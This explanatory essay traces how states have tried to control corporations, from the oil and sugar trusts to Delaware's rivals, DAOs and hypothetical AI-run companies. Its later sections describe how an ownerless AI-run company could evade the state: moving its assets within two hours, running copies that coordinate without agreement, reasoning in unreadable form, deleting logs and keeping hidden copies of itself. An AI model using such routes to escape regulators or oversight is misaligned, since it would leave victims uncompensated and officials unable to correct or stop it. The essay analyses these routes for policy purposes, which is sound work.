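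The new company soon bought four refineries in Pennsylvania, which gave it control of 98% of the country's sugar refining, according to Origins' *A Sweet Beginning*. The federal government sued under the Sherman Act, the 1890 antitrust law. In 1895 the Supreme Court ruled for the company, reasoning that refining sugar was manufacturing and that Congress could regulate only commerce between states. Less than five years after New York ended North River's charter, the combination was larger than before and in a stronger legal position.

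### Standard Oil

From 1882, nine trustees in New York held 34,993 of Standard Oil of Ohio's 35,000 shares, and the company's directors held the other seven. The trustees also held shares in dozens of other oil companies. Ohio officials said they did not learn of the trust agreement until late 1889. Attorney General David Watson sued the next year, although influential Ohioans urged him not to, according to The Observatory's *The Breaking Up of the Trust*, a chapter from the journalist Ida Tarbell's history of the company.

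The Ohio Supreme Court ruled against Standard Oil in *State v. Standard Oil Co* on 2 March 1892. Judge Minshall treated the shareholders' agreement as the company's own act and held that the company had no power to join a monopoly run from another state. But a statute barred any suit to forfeit a charter more than five years after the offence, and the state's ignorance of the offence did not extend the deadline. The company therefore kept its charter and lost only the power to take part in the trust. The court warned it not to let the trustees vote its shares or collect its dividends.

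The trust then announced that it would wind up, in what Tarbell called an "apparent dissolution". The trustees divided the business among about twenty companies, but the same small group of men held the controlling stakes in all of them and kept running them together. In 1899 they moved the shares into one of the twenty, Standard Oil of New Jersey, which became the parent of the rest.

The federal government sued in 1906, and in May 1911, nineteen years after the Ohio ruling, the Supreme Court ordered the New Jersey company to give up 33 subsidiaries. It had to distribute their shares to its own shareholders, so the same people at first owned all the separated companies, and real competition between the companies took years to develop.

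Ohio's court had authority over one company in a nationwide group. It could break that company's formal tie to the trust, but it could not stop the shareholders from finding another way to cooperate. The federal government could sue the whole group, and by 1911 the Supreme Court was reading federal power over commerce more broadly than it had in the sugar case.

### Choosing which law applies

The internal affairs doctrine let the trusts use New Jersey's law without moving their refineries. Under this rule, wherever a company does business, the law of the place where it is incorporated governs its internal organization, including shareholders' votes, directors' duties and the right to sue on the company's behalf. Even if a Delaware company has all its offices, staff and shareholders in California, a California judge will normally apply Delaware law to a dispute between its shareholders and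 directors.

The internal affairs doctrine prevents states from imposing contradictory obligations on a company. A company with shareholders in fifty states could not hold a valid election if each state set its own voting rules. California has nevertheless tried, by statute, to apply some of its own rules to private companies that do most of their business there and have mostly Californian shareholders. In 2005 the Delaware Supreme Court refused to apply that statute to a Delaware company.

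A company cannot choose which pollution, employment or criminal laws apply to it by choosing where to charter, because those laws depend on where it acts. But many American courts use the law of the chartering state to decide whether to pierce the corporate veil. The choice of state can therefore affect people the company injures, even though they had no part in that choice.

#### From New Jersey to Delaware

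Charter fees became an important source of income for New Jersey, so other states had a reason to compete. When Delaware adopted a new constitution in 1897 that banned special charters, it copied New Jersey's law (Lamoreaux 2023, *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations in the Gilded Age*).

In 1913 Woodrow Wilson, New Jersey's governor and the president-elect, signed seven antitrust laws known as the Seven Sisters. They restricted the holding companies that had drawn big business to the state. *Jurisdictional Competition and Corporate Law* (2025) gives the standard account, in which these laws drove corporations to Delaware. New Jersey repealed most of the restrictions within a few years, but Delaware kept its lead. By then it had a reputation for stability, and as a small state that relied heavily on charter fees, it could be expected to keep its law attractive to companies.

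#### Leaving Delaware

Moving a charter has since become much easier. In a typical conversion, the board approves a plan, the shareholders vote, and the company files papers in both states. The company remains the same legal person and keeps its contracts and debts. Until 2022 Delaware required every shareholder to consent to a conversion, so companies usually moved by merging into a new company elsewhere. Delaware now requires approval from only a majority of the voting stock.

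The current wave of departures from Delaware began after a judge there cancelled Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla in January 2024. Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas that June. Among public companies worth at least $250 million, 33 left Delaware between January 2024 and 1 July 2026, mostly for Texas or Nevada, and five moved in, according to *DExit Trends*, a count by the economic consulting firm Analysis Group. Twelve of the 33 left in the first half of 2026, including Dell, which was worth $258 billion.

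Nearly 3,600 American companies of that size trade on the main US exchanges, so the departures are a small fraction of the total. Delaware also attracted 87% of the companies in this size range that went public in the first half of 2026, up from 77% in 2025. Its share by market value was only 7%, because Musk's SpaceX went public as a Texas corporation at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. *More on "DExit"* (2026) reports a "sharp increase" in new Delaware incorporations among businesses of every size in 2025. Lawyers interviewed for Anderson's *The race for corporate America* (2026) saw no mass exodus and expected most of the interest to come from companies run by their founders.

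Some companies move to save money. Sonoma Pharmaceuticals told its shareholders that it paid Delaware $200,000 a year and would pay Nevada $650. Others want protection from lawsuits. Nevada makes directors liable only for fraud, intentional misconduct or knowingly breaking the law. Since 2025, Texas has let public companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3% of the stock, that shareholders must own before they can sue on the company's behalf.

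That threshold could end most oversight suits at a very large company. ExxonMobil was worth about $565 billion when it moved its legal home to Texas on 1 July 2026, so 3% of its shares would have cost about $17 billion. ExxonMobil (2026) said it had no plans to adopt optional rules that reduce shareholders' rights. The company was formerly Standard Oil of New Jersey, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the move would be its first change of legal home since 1882. Its directors had not met in New Jersey for more than forty years.

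Courts give shareholders little help in blocking a move. In *Maffei v. Palkon* (February 2025), shareholders of the travel company TripAdvisor objected that converting to a Nevada corporation would protect its directors and controlling shareholder from lawsuits. The Delaware Supreme Court applied the business judgment rule, according to *Is “DExit” real?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). The directors were not trying to escape any particular claim, and the court considered the benefit of avoiding future ones too speculative. Shareholders can still vote against a move, as they did at Archer Aviation in June 2026, but a vote offers less protection at Dell, whose founder controls 78% of the votes.

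#### Delaware's response

Delaware responded to the departures with a law, SB 21, enacted on 25 March 2025. It concerns deals in which a company's directors or controlling shareholder have a conflict of interest. Suppose someone who controls a company sells it a building he owns. Under earlier court decisions, he could avoid close judicial review only if both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders approved the price. Troutman's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains that either approval is now enough, except in deals where a controlling shareholder buys out the others. The law also limits shareholders' access to company records, which they often use to find evidence for lawsuits.

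A shareholder of Clearway Energy challenged the law in a suit over the company's $117 million purchase from its controlling shareholder. He argued that the legislature had taken away part of the Court of Chancery's constitutional authority and could not apply the new rules to deals already made. In February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court rejected both arguments, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026).

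### A race to the bottom or to better law

Critics have long thought that this competition rewards the states with the weakest laws. Justice Louis Brandeis called it a race "of laxity" in 1933. In 1974 William Cary, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that Delaware favoured managers because managers decide where to incorporate and the state needs the incorporation fees. He wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

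Ralph Winter, a law professor, replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a company chartered in a state whose law let managers cheat them. The company would find it harder to raise money and would be easier to take over, so managers would have good reason to choose a state that protects investors. States would then compete by improving their law.

The evidence for Winter's argument is mixed. A 2001 study by Robert Daines found that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, but Guhan Subramanian reported in 2004 that the difference had disappeared for later years. The argument is also stronger for a company about to sell shares to the public than for one that already has. A founder with most of the votes can change the rules after investors have paid, and may care more about avoiding lawsuits than about a slightly lower share price.

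SB 21 supports both accounts. Its defenders say Delaware restored predictability after confusing court decisions. Its critics call it the "Billionaire's Bill" and ask whether influential companies can write their own law, as Husch Blackwell's *DEXIT* reports. Companies do take part in making state law. Before Archer asked its shareholders to approve a move to Texas, its chief legal officer testified to committees in both houses of the Texas legislature about proposed changes to state law, according to LexBlog's *July Reincorporation Update* (2026).

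Even if Winter is right, competition protects only investors. The shareholders of a judgment-proof chemical company would prefer a state that leaves it alone, and the neighbours it endangers have no vote on where it incorporates.

A company that moves for friendlier law cannot be sure the law will stay friendly. In November 2026 Texas elected a Democratic governor and attorney general who had promised to regulate industry more, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*. *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026), a Bloomberg column in Newsday, predicted that they would weaken technology executives' influence over the state's corporate law. But the legislature would have to change the statutes, and a company that disliked the changes could move again.

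### What other states can do

A state cannot dissolve a company chartered elsewhere, but it can restrict what the company does within its borders. The Supreme Court held in *Paul v. Virginia* (1869) that corporations do not share citizens' constitutional right to do business in every state. States still require out-of-state companies, called "foreign corporations" in law, to register before opening local offices or factories. They can tax these companies, make them appoint an agent to receive lawsuits, and cancel the registration of those that break the rules.

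Lamoreaux thinks historians have exaggerated the race to the bottom because they overlook these powers. She found that after New Jersey loosened its law, most states revised their own only gradually and kept many restrictions. They also made corporations chartered elsewhere follow the same rules as local ones and pay new taxes. In the early twentieth century, some western and southern states sued the trusts more often, even as eastern states lost interest.

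#### Texas and Waters-Pierce

The Waters-Pierce Oil Company, chartered in Missouri and majority-owned by Standard Oil, sold most of the kerosene in Texas. In 1897 a Texas court cancelled its permit to do business in the state because the company had violated the antitrust law, and the US Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1900.

The company's president, Henry Clay Pierce, then dissolved it and formed another Missouri company with the same name and business. He swore that the new company had no connection with Standard Oil, and Texas gave it a new permit. Standard Oil had secretly kept its stake in another person's name. Investigators in Missouri uncovered the arrangement in 1906.

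Texas sued again, and in 1907 a jury imposed penalties of more than $1.6 million and the court banned the company from the state. The US Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in January 1909, and a court-appointed receiver took control of the company's Texas property. The company paid about $1.8 million, including interest, and a new firm bought its Texas business.

When Texas took away a permit in 1900, the owners replaced it within weeks. In 1909 they paid, because the state held tanks, warehouses and other property that they could not move. The effort still took twelve years, and the new firm included people from the old one.

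Lamoreaux rejects the idea that states gave up prosecuting the trusts because the trusts could leave. The states most likely to reduce their prosecutions were those where big companies had invested most heavily in plants that would be hard to move. She thinks local politics mattered more, especially the strength of farmers' groups. Her evidence is good for oil and farm machinery, but a company that serves customers from far away may have little local property for a state to seize.

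#### Modern limits

The Constitution now restricts host states more tightly. A state generally cannot require a company to register if it only ships goods in from elsewhere, and it usually cannot tax a company more heavily just because another state chartered it. It can still ban a product no matter who makes it. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California forbid the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs.

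A state's courts must generally enforce an award of damages made in another state, so an injured customer can pursue a company's assets anywhere in the country. They do not have to enforce a penalty for breaking another state's law, so assets within that state are especially important when it wants to punish a company.

### Leaving the debts behind

A company can also avoid a judgment without leaving the state, by selling its business to a new company and leaving the debts with the old one. The buyer of a company's assets ordinarily does not take on its liabilities. If a bakery sells its ovens for a fair price, its creditors lose nothing, because they can collect from the proceeds. The rule also makes it easier to rescue a failing business, since few people would buy the ovens if they also had to take on the bakery's old lawsuits.

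Under exceptions known as successor liability, American courts make the buyer pay the seller's debts if it agreed to take them on, if the sale was really a merger, if the buyer is merely the old company under another name, or if the parties designed the sale to defraud creditors. Judges look for the same owners and managers on both sides, so an owner can lower the risk that the buyer will be held liable by selling to someone who appears unconnected to the company.

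California added another exception in *Ray v. Alad Corporation* (1977). Herbert Ray fell from a defective ladder in 1969. The company that made it had sold its factory, name and customer list the year before and then dissolved. The buyer kept making the same ladders with the same workers. The California Supreme Court held the buyer liable, although its owners were different, because the sale had left Ray with no one else to sue and the buyer was benefiting from the old company's reputation. Only a few states have followed this decision. The rule helps victims, but it can lower the price a company gets for a working business, which leaves less money for its other creditors.

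Creditors can also ask a court to undo a transfer. They usually have to show that the owner meant to cheat them, or that the company was insolvent and received less than the assets were worth. Fraudulent transfer laws are useful in obvious cases, such as when an owner sells a $500,000 machine to his brother for $1,000. They work less well if the owner has already moved the machine abroad, or if the creditors cannot afford a lawyer.

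#### Phoenix companies

A phoenix company is a new company that carries on the business of a failed one, usually with the same people in charge. Suppose a builder's company owes £300,000 in taxes and wages. He sells its vans and tools to his new company for a small sum, puts the old company into liquidation, and goes back to work on the same sites. If he does this every two years, he can undercut competitors who pay their taxes.

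Some phoenix companies are legal and useful. An honest owner whose biggest customer went bankrupt may buy back the equipment at a fair price and save jobs. Abuse is therefore hard to measure, because an investigator has to work out whether the owner planned the failure. Consultants working for three Australian government agencies estimated that illegal phoenix activity cost between A$2.85 billion and A$5.13 billion in 2015–16. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2024 that phoenix companies had cost the tax authority at least £500 million in 2022–23, about 15% of the tax debt it lost that year.

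A British director whose company goes into insolvent liquidation may not run a business with a similar name for five years, with some exceptions. Breaking this rule is an offence and can make the director liable for the new company's debts, but a director can avoid the rule by choosing a completely different name. The audit office found that of 6,274 directors banned between 2018 and 2024, the Insolvency Service had recorded only seven as banned for phoenix activity. Others may have received bans for related misconduct, such as failing to pay taxes.

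Australia now gives every director a permanent identification number, which makes it easier to connect a new company with the same director's earlier failed companies. In November 2025, Britain began requiring directors to verify their identities. An owner can still escape detection under both measures by having a stand-in serve as director.

#### The Texas two-step

Large companies have used a more elaborate method, which relies on a Texas law that lets a company divide itself into two and decide which gets each asset and debt. The company puts its business in one of the new companies and the claims against it in the other. The company with the claims then files for bankruptcy, which stops the lawsuits against it while a judge considers a settlement. Its lawyers usually ask the judge to protect the rest of the group as well.

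In October 2021, Johnson & Johnson, which makes drugs and medical devices, faced about 38,000 lawsuits from people who said its talcum powder had given them cancer. It moved the claims into a new subsidiary, LTL Management, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. Johnson & Johnson said bankruptcy would treat claimants more equally than jury trials, in which one person might win millions and another nothing. The claimants objected that a company worth more than $400 billion was using a procedure meant for companies that cannot pay.

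To protect itself from a charge of cheating creditors, Johnson & Johnson had promised LTL enough money to cover the claims, up to about $61.5 billion. In January 2023 a federal appeals court dismissed the bankruptcy because this promise meant LTL was not in financial distress. Within hours of the case formally ending, LTL filed again with a smaller promise and lost again. A third attempt, through another subsidiary in Texas, failed in March 2025.

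If the parent in a two-step gives the new company too little money, creditors can attack the division as fraudulent, and if it gives enough, a judge may decide that the new company does not need bankruptcy. Not all courts apply the same test. Georgia-Pacific, a maker of paper and building products, used a similar plan in North Carolina in 2017, and judges there let the bankruptcy hold up asbestos lawsuits for years. Even Johnson & Johnson's failed attempts delayed most talc trials for long periods while some plaintiffs were dying.

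### Finding the owners

Successor liability, directors' bans and host-state rules are easier to enforce if officials know who is behind a company. Most American states do not ask founders to name the owners. Congress tried to fix this with the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required most small companies to tell the Treasury Department who owned at least a quarter of the company or had substantial control over it. About 32 million companies were due to report. The register was closed to the public, but police and regulators could use it.

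The Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025, saying it wanted to spare small businesses the burden. Twenty-one states sued on 27 October 2026 to restore the requirement. The exemption covers 99.9% of businesses, according to *Attorney General Ellison sues to block Trump Administration's gift to fraudsters* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026), and the states argue that it leaves the law nearly useless.

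The register imposed a small burden on most companies, which had to file one short form and update it when something changed. The benefit is harder to estimate, because a criminal can lie on the form. A false answer would still have been useful to prosecutors, since proving that someone lied to the Treasury can be easier than proving what he did with the money. Without the register, investigators can still subpoena banks and follow payments from one company to the next, but a case that passes through several shell companies can take months, which gives the owners time to form more.

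### An organization without a charter

Some organizations avoid this trail of filings by never asking for a charter. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group that manages money or software through programs on a blockchain, a shared database that no single person controls. Members typically vote with digital tokens, and the programs can carry out the result automatically.

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner ran bZeroX, an ordinary LLC whose software let people trade cryptocurrency with borrowed money. In August 2021 they transferred control to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), later called Ooki DAO. Kistner had told its members that the change would make the business "future-proof" against regulators. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates this kind of trading, thought the software was an unregistered exchange. In September 2022 it settled with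 the two founders and their company for $250,000 and sued the DAO in a federal court in California.

The CFTC had to deliver the lawsuit to an organization with no office or officers, so it submitted the papers through the help box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Several cryptocurrency groups told the court that this was not enough, and that a DAO was a technology that nobody could sue. In December 2022 Judge William Orrick rejected both arguments. He held that the DAO had received adequate notice, since members had discussed the case in the forum, and that the token holders had formed an unincorporated association, which is a group of people who act together for a common purpose without a charter.

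Nobody appeared in court to defend Ooki DAO, so no opponent tested the CFTC's case at trial. In June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment that imposed a $643,542 penalty, banned the DAO from the trading business and ordered it to shut down its website. Closing a website does not delete programs from a blockchain, so someone with enough technical skill may still be able to use them.

The members may have risked more than the DAO did. In November 2021 a hacker stole about $55 million through the same software, and some of the victims sued. In March 2023 another federal judge in California let their negligence claim proceed on the theory that the token holders were partners in a general partnership. Under that theory, even someone who had bought a few tokens and voted once could owe the group's debts. Several US states now offer DAOs a legal form with limited liability, which gives members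 a reason to register their DAO.

An anonymous member who keeps money on a blockchain may not worry about this liability, because a victim would have to identify him to collect. In the Ooki case, the CFTC collected its settlement from two founders whose names it knew.

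## Whether these powers would bind a company run by AI

AI agents already run a few small businesses for human owners. An AI agent manages Andon Market, a San Francisco shop owned by Andon Labs, which tests AI by giving it businesses to run. In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with suppliers. It lost money, partly because employees persuaded it to give discounts. A second trial with newer models went better.

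Existing law covers businesses like Andon Market. A customer who slips on a wet floor there can sue the company that owns the shop, and an official who wants to close it knows whom to contact. In an AI-run company, AI agents make the business decisions without routine human direction. The harder case is an AI-run company that no human owns and whose agents no human can overrule. The law may already allow such a company to exist.

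### Can a company have no human behind it?

Software cannot own property or make a contract in its own name. In 2014 Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued that it could do both through an LLC. An LLC's members govern it through an operating agreement, which can settle almost everything about how the company makes decisions.

In Bayern's example, a founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member. She adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular program decides, and gives the company the program, a computer and some money. Then she resigns. The LLC still exists and its agreement still applies, but it has no members who could change the agreement. The program therefore controls the LLC, which is a legal person, although the program itself is not.

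The resignation is the weak step, because LLC statutes are generally designed for companies with at least one member. Under the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model that many states have adopted, an LLC must dissolve after 90 consecutive days without a member. Delaware allows 90 days for a new member to join and New York allows 180, unless the operating agreement sets a different period. The uniform act lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change, and the 90-day rule is not among them, so a founder could try to remove it. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who examined the New York and uniform statutes, concluded that a memberless LLC could last only briefly under either. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, also found Bayern's reading of both statutes questionable.

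Bayern had a second method that avoids the deadline:

1. The founder forms two LLCs, A and B, with identical operating agreements that put the same program in charge.
2. She makes A a member of B, and B a member of A.
3. She withdraws from both.

Each LLC now has exactly one member, and the statutes allow that member to be another company. LoPucki thinks this arrangement would probably work in all or nearly all US states. No court appears to have ruled on it, and a judge might refuse to accept that two companies that own each other have real owners.

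Bayern thought a corporation could not run this way, since corporate statutes call for a board of human directors. But Delaware's statute lets a charter provide otherwise. LoPucki tested this by filing a charter for BA 230 Corporation which said that it would have no board and that BA 230 LLC would manage it. The state accepted the filing.

Delaware's secretary of state interprets the current formation rules as requiring human involvement. LoPucki's experiment is consistent with this, because a human filed the papers, but it suggests that the state does not check whether a human stays in charge afterwards. Delaware also requires a company to name a human contact for its registered agent, the local representative who accepts lawsuits for it, but the contact only has to receive messages.

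LoPucki examined eight types of company from outside the United States, including the British company and the German GmbH. All needed an owner from the start, but that owner could be another company. Most also required a human director or representative, but he thought only Switzerland and China gave that person a role beyond following instructions and being someone to blame.

An AI-run company could hire a human where the law requires one. Nominee directors lend their names to companies and do what the client tells them, and the client can usually dismiss them without giving a reason. LoPucki cites newspaper reports of two people who were each listed as directors of more than 4,000 companies, which would leave about half an hour a year for each company if they worked 2,000 hours a year.

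### Why one state could not simply forbid it

LoPucki expects some people to launch companies run by AI as soon as they can. A founder might want to avoid blame for what the software does, support a cause after her death, or see what happens. He doubts that states could stop her. If Delaware insisted on a human controller, she could form the company in Nevada or the Cayman Islands, and the internal affairs doctrine would let it remain under that jurisdiction's law while doing business elsewhere.

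Many governments would be reluctant to refuse a charter to a company run by AI, because they earn money from charters. LoPucki reports that charter fees and taxes supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in 2005. He expects competition among governments for charters to end in "no meaningful regulation at all".

A ban would also be hard to enforce if officials did not know who controlled each company. The United States and 36 other members of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, had agreed that officials should be able to find out. When LoPucki wrote, a bill to make American companies name their controllers had been stuck in Congress for nine years. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in 2025, so his pessimism on this point has so far been justified.

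He makes a stronger case that no single state can prevent these companies from existing than that no state can control them. He accepts that a government can seize whatever assets a company keeps within its borders and can set conditions on foreign companies that operate there. He replies, correctly, that governments seldom use these powers to regulate how foreign companies are run, but Texas used them effectively against Waters-Pierce. Congress, which does not depend on charter fees, could also set a minimum standard for every state.

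LoPucki also assumes that governments will fail to regulate the software directly. Much of his conclusion depends on this assumption, though he says he did not analyse the technology. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order took two AI models offline worldwide in an evening, wherever the companies using them were chartered. The order would not have worked the same way on a model that a company ran on its own hidden computers.

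### Machine corporations

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) looks at what AI-run companies might do in large numbers. It calls them machine corporations, or M-corps. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.

*AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) summarizes a scenario in which thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands, which already charters decentralized autonomous organizations, and do business in the United States or Europe. When a regulator acts against one of them, the group immediately files court challenges, moves whatever the regulator could reach to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold it. Markovic compares this to a Sybil attack, in which one person floods a computer network with false identities, though here each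 identity is a real company that can sue.

Hoel and Aguirre think M-corps would have an advantage over honest competitors. A human manager who breaks the law risks prison as well as a fine, while an M-corp risks only a fine or dissolution. The companies therefore look "tailor-made for anti-social work and skullduggery". To prove intent, prosecutors would have to search records of the AI's reasoning, which could run to millions or billions of documents. Some developers are also training models to reason in a form that people find hard to read, called neuralese.

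An AI that runs a company could also use the rights that companies have won over several centuries. *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (Hoel, 2026) gives the example of paying for election campaigns. At least four US states prohibit AI personhood, but those laws might not help, because the legal person would be an ordinary company run by an AI.

Hoel and Aguirre's main remedy is to put a human in charge of every company that a jurisdiction charters or admits. That person would have to be identifiable to officials, have "real control" over the company and answer for its conduct. They also want a national registry that links AI agents to human supervisors, as a number plate links a car to its owner. AI systems would have to reason in a form that people can follow, and the makers of opaque agents would bear more of the liability for harm. New international standards against money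 laundering could keep M-corps out of the banking system.

Hoel and Aguirre admit they have not worked out how to stop people from taking money to be the responsible human. The use of nominee directors shows that many people would accept if the job carried little risk. Fewer would accept if they could go to prison for what the company did, and those who did might insist on the power to stop the company. Some people would still be desperate enough to sign, and it would be harsh to imprison them for decisions they could not have understood. The requirement of "real control" is therefore the most important part of the proposal, and also the hardest to verify from a form.

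They also leave open how far one country may restrict companies formed in another. US states already have considerable power over out-of-state companies, so this seems less of an obstacle than identifying M-corps.

### What happens to each power

Prison, disgrace and disqualification work on people, so if no human controls a company, the state has nobody to imprison or disqualify. LoPucki adds that friends and relatives can put pressure on a human manager when a plan is legal but abhorrent, but software has no friends or relatives.

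The company would also lack human employees who might refuse to carry out a harmful plan. An AI agent can refuse too, if its developer trained it to. But when a plan needs fifty people, each of them decides separately whether to take part, while fifty copies of one model will probably all refuse or all comply. LoPucki points out that copies can predict one another's behaviour, so they could cooperate without making an agreement that an investigator might discover.

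Crimes that require intent pose a problem. American courts usually convict a company on the basis of an employee's crime, and if software made the decision, there might be no guilty employee. Prosecutors could turn to the founder, but LoPucki thinks that someone who only told a program to make as much money as possible might escape conviction for a crime that resulted from the program's decision, or perhaps be convicted only on a lesser charge of recklessness. Civil claims and offences that require no intent avoid this difficulty, since the state only has to prove what the company did.

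Markovic notes that under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a claim for harm by arguing that the AI acted on its own. This helps victims who can find the developer or user, but does little for those who find only an empty company.

Veil piercing works only if the company has an owner with money. In Bayern's arrangement, each LLC's only owner is the other LLC. Chesterman describes a similar problem: if a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to collect from the car, which owns nothing.

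A court might instead make sister companies pay each other's debts, a remedy that New York's highest court suggested the injured man in *Walkovszky* could seek against ten taxi companies. LoPucki thinks this would be harder if copies of a program ran the companies. When one person runs many companies, a court has a reason to treat them as a single business, but each copy could run only one. A judge might give that distinction little weight if a thousand companies had the same code and goal and regularly passed money to each other. The judge would still have to decide whether the copies were one controller or a thousand, and *How to Count AIs* (2026) treats this problem as serious enough to need a new legal form, the A-corp.

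Dissolving a company run by AI would be easier to justify than dissolving an ordinary one. Judges often spare a company because closing it would hurt employees, tenants or members, and a company without staff or human owners has fewer such people to protect. Dissolution would also achieve less. LoPucki notes that if the same software runs companies in three jurisdictions, revoking one charter has no effect on the other two.

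In another of his examples, ten jurisdictions are each 90% likely to ban AI-run companies. A system with a company in each could expect one to survive on average. If the ten decide independently, there is about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that all of them adopt the ban and a 65% chance that at least one does not. Governments tend to copy each other, so the real chance of a complete ban could be much higher. A surviving charter would also be less useful if the other nine jurisdictions refused to let the company do business.

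Purpose clauses would lose most of the people who enforce them, since a company without human shareholders has none who could object when it departs from its purpose. Striking companies off the register for missed filings would be a weak check, because software is good at meeting deadlines. The state could still freeze a bank account, seize a server, suspend a licence or ban a product. These powers do not rely on fear of punishment, and officials can use them before they know who or what controls the company.

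### An illustration: two hours against seven months

Suppose an AI-run company learns that Delaware has sued to dissolve it. It pays for a new Delaware company through the state's one-hour service, which cost $1,000 when LoPucki wrote. It then sends the new company its money in bitcoin, which takes about an hour if the recipient waits for the customary six confirmations. The whole move takes two hours. Official action has usually taken much longer:

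| Action | Time |
|---|---|
| Form a Delaware company | 1 hour |
| Send it the money in bitcoin | About 1 hour |
| Commerce Department letter to Anthropic, until the models went offline | One evening |
| British registry removes a company that does not answer its letters | About 3 months at the quickest |
| British public-interest investigation, before any court case | 4 to 5 months |
| Delaware's suit against the Backpage LLCs, until the consent judgment | About 7 months |
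| Japan's case against the Unification Church, until a liquidator took over | 29 months |

The company would have seven months, or about 5,000 hours, before a judgment like the one against Backpage. It would need to move only once, which would take about two hours, or one hour if it had already formed the second company.

The illustration favours the company by assuming that everything valuable can travel over the internet and that the company gets a warning. A judge can freeze an account without telling the owner first, just as British judges can appoint a provisional liquidator without warning. The company would then learn of the order when a payment failed, and its ability to move in two hours would not help. But the order has to name the right account, and a company that moved its takings elsewhere every night would leave only a day's money to freeze.

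### Banks, computers and customers

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), which argues that AI rights can be reconciled with AI safety, regards the problem of keeping an off-switch as "already solved" for AI-run corporations, because governments can dissolve the corporations they create. Dissolution ends the corporation as a legal person, but it does not necessarily stop the software that ran it. If that software can form another company in an hour, dissolving the first may not interrupt its business for long.

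A better argument for the state's power is that an AI-run company would depend on other businesses, which the state can give orders to. Since 2018, American banks have had to ask a company opening an account to name a human with significant responsibility for managing it and anyone who owns a quarter or more of it. An AI-run company with no such human would have to lie or hire a nominee. The bank can close the account if it finds out, and has to report suspicious transactions to the government. A company can hold cryptocurrency without a bank, but most landlords and wholesalers want ordinary money, and in most large economies the exchanges that convert between the two also have to check their customers.

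The company also needs somewhere to run its software. If it rents computers from a cloud provider or pays a developer for access to a model, a court can order the supplier to cut it off. This dependence varies with the business. LoPucki thought a program simple enough to operate vending machines could run on a computer worth a few hundred dollars, but a business that had to adapt to changing conditions would need far more expensive equipment. The systems most able to do harm are therefore likely to be among the easier ones to find, as long as they need large data centres. This protection is weaker if anyone can download a capable model, and LoPucki warned that software could keep encrypted copies of itself in several countries.

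Officials can also reach a company through its registered agent. One agent may represent thousands of companies, so an investigator who finds a suspicious company can ask its agent which other clients gave the same contact or paid from the same account. Selling to customers creates more points of contact. An online shop needs a payment processor and usually a marketplace or search engine to send it buyers, and it has to deliver its goods somewhere. Bayern's vending machine company would have to hire people to install and refill the machines, and an official could tow the machines away.

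These suppliers are especially useful against copies. A thousand sister companies may each have their own charter but share one cloud provider, and a single order to that provider could stop them all. But the order would have to identify them, and the law has a gap here. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an AI agent can now create other agents, including lasting copies of itself, without registering them or recording the legal authority under which each one acts. A registry like the one Hoel and Aguirre propose would help if agents had to show their registration before opening an account or renting a computer, but without that requirement it would mostly list law-abiding agents.

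Control through suppliers also has drawbacks. A bank that fears a penalty may refuse harmless customers, and an order against a cloud provider can affect the wrong account. Suppliers in another country may ignore the order. The state would need to provide the kind of prompt hearing that Anthropic lacked in June 2026, probably to far more companies.

### Better evidence and something to lose

The records that Hoel and Aguirre expect to overwhelm prosecutors could make an AI-run company easier to investigate. AI agents usually work through text, and the company or its suppliers may keep every message and instruction, whereas human executives can agree on a crime in person and leave nothing in writing. Investigators can use their own AI to search a billion documents. They can also give a copy of the model the same instructions and see what it does, which they can't do with a human executive.

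An American executive can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate her, but since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) the Supreme Court has not allowed a corporation to withhold its records on that ground. A court could therefore order a company run by AI to hand over any records it keeps of the AI's reasoning, even if they incriminate the company.

This advantage depends on the records being complete and accurate. A model's written reasoning does not always reflect what led to its decision. A company that expects an investigation can delete its logs, as Arthur Andersen's employees shredded paper, or use a model that reasons in neuralese, an internal representation that people can't read. Rules that require companies to keep readable records, preferably with someone else holding a copy, would help prosecutors more than longer prison sentences would.

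A successful company would also have assets that it could not move in two hours. Andon Market has a location and regular customers, and another business might have a brand, a warehouse or a licence that took a year to get. *How to Count AIs* argues that AI-run companies would respond rationally to liability. Software might be easier to deter than people in one respect, since it would be less likely to forget about a fine or take a foolish risk out of pride. But it would also be quick to notice when a crime was profitable. Under the inequality for deterring a company that cares only about money, crime would often be profitable for a company with few reachable assets.

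LoPucki objects that the state cannot deter a company run by AI from its goals, because the company values its own survival only as a way to achieve them. He accepts that the state can deter it from using particular methods, which concedes more than he suggests, because most law concerns methods. For example, a state allows a company to make money, but not by defrauding or poisoning people. The objection is more serious when the goal itself is harmful, such as financing terrorism.

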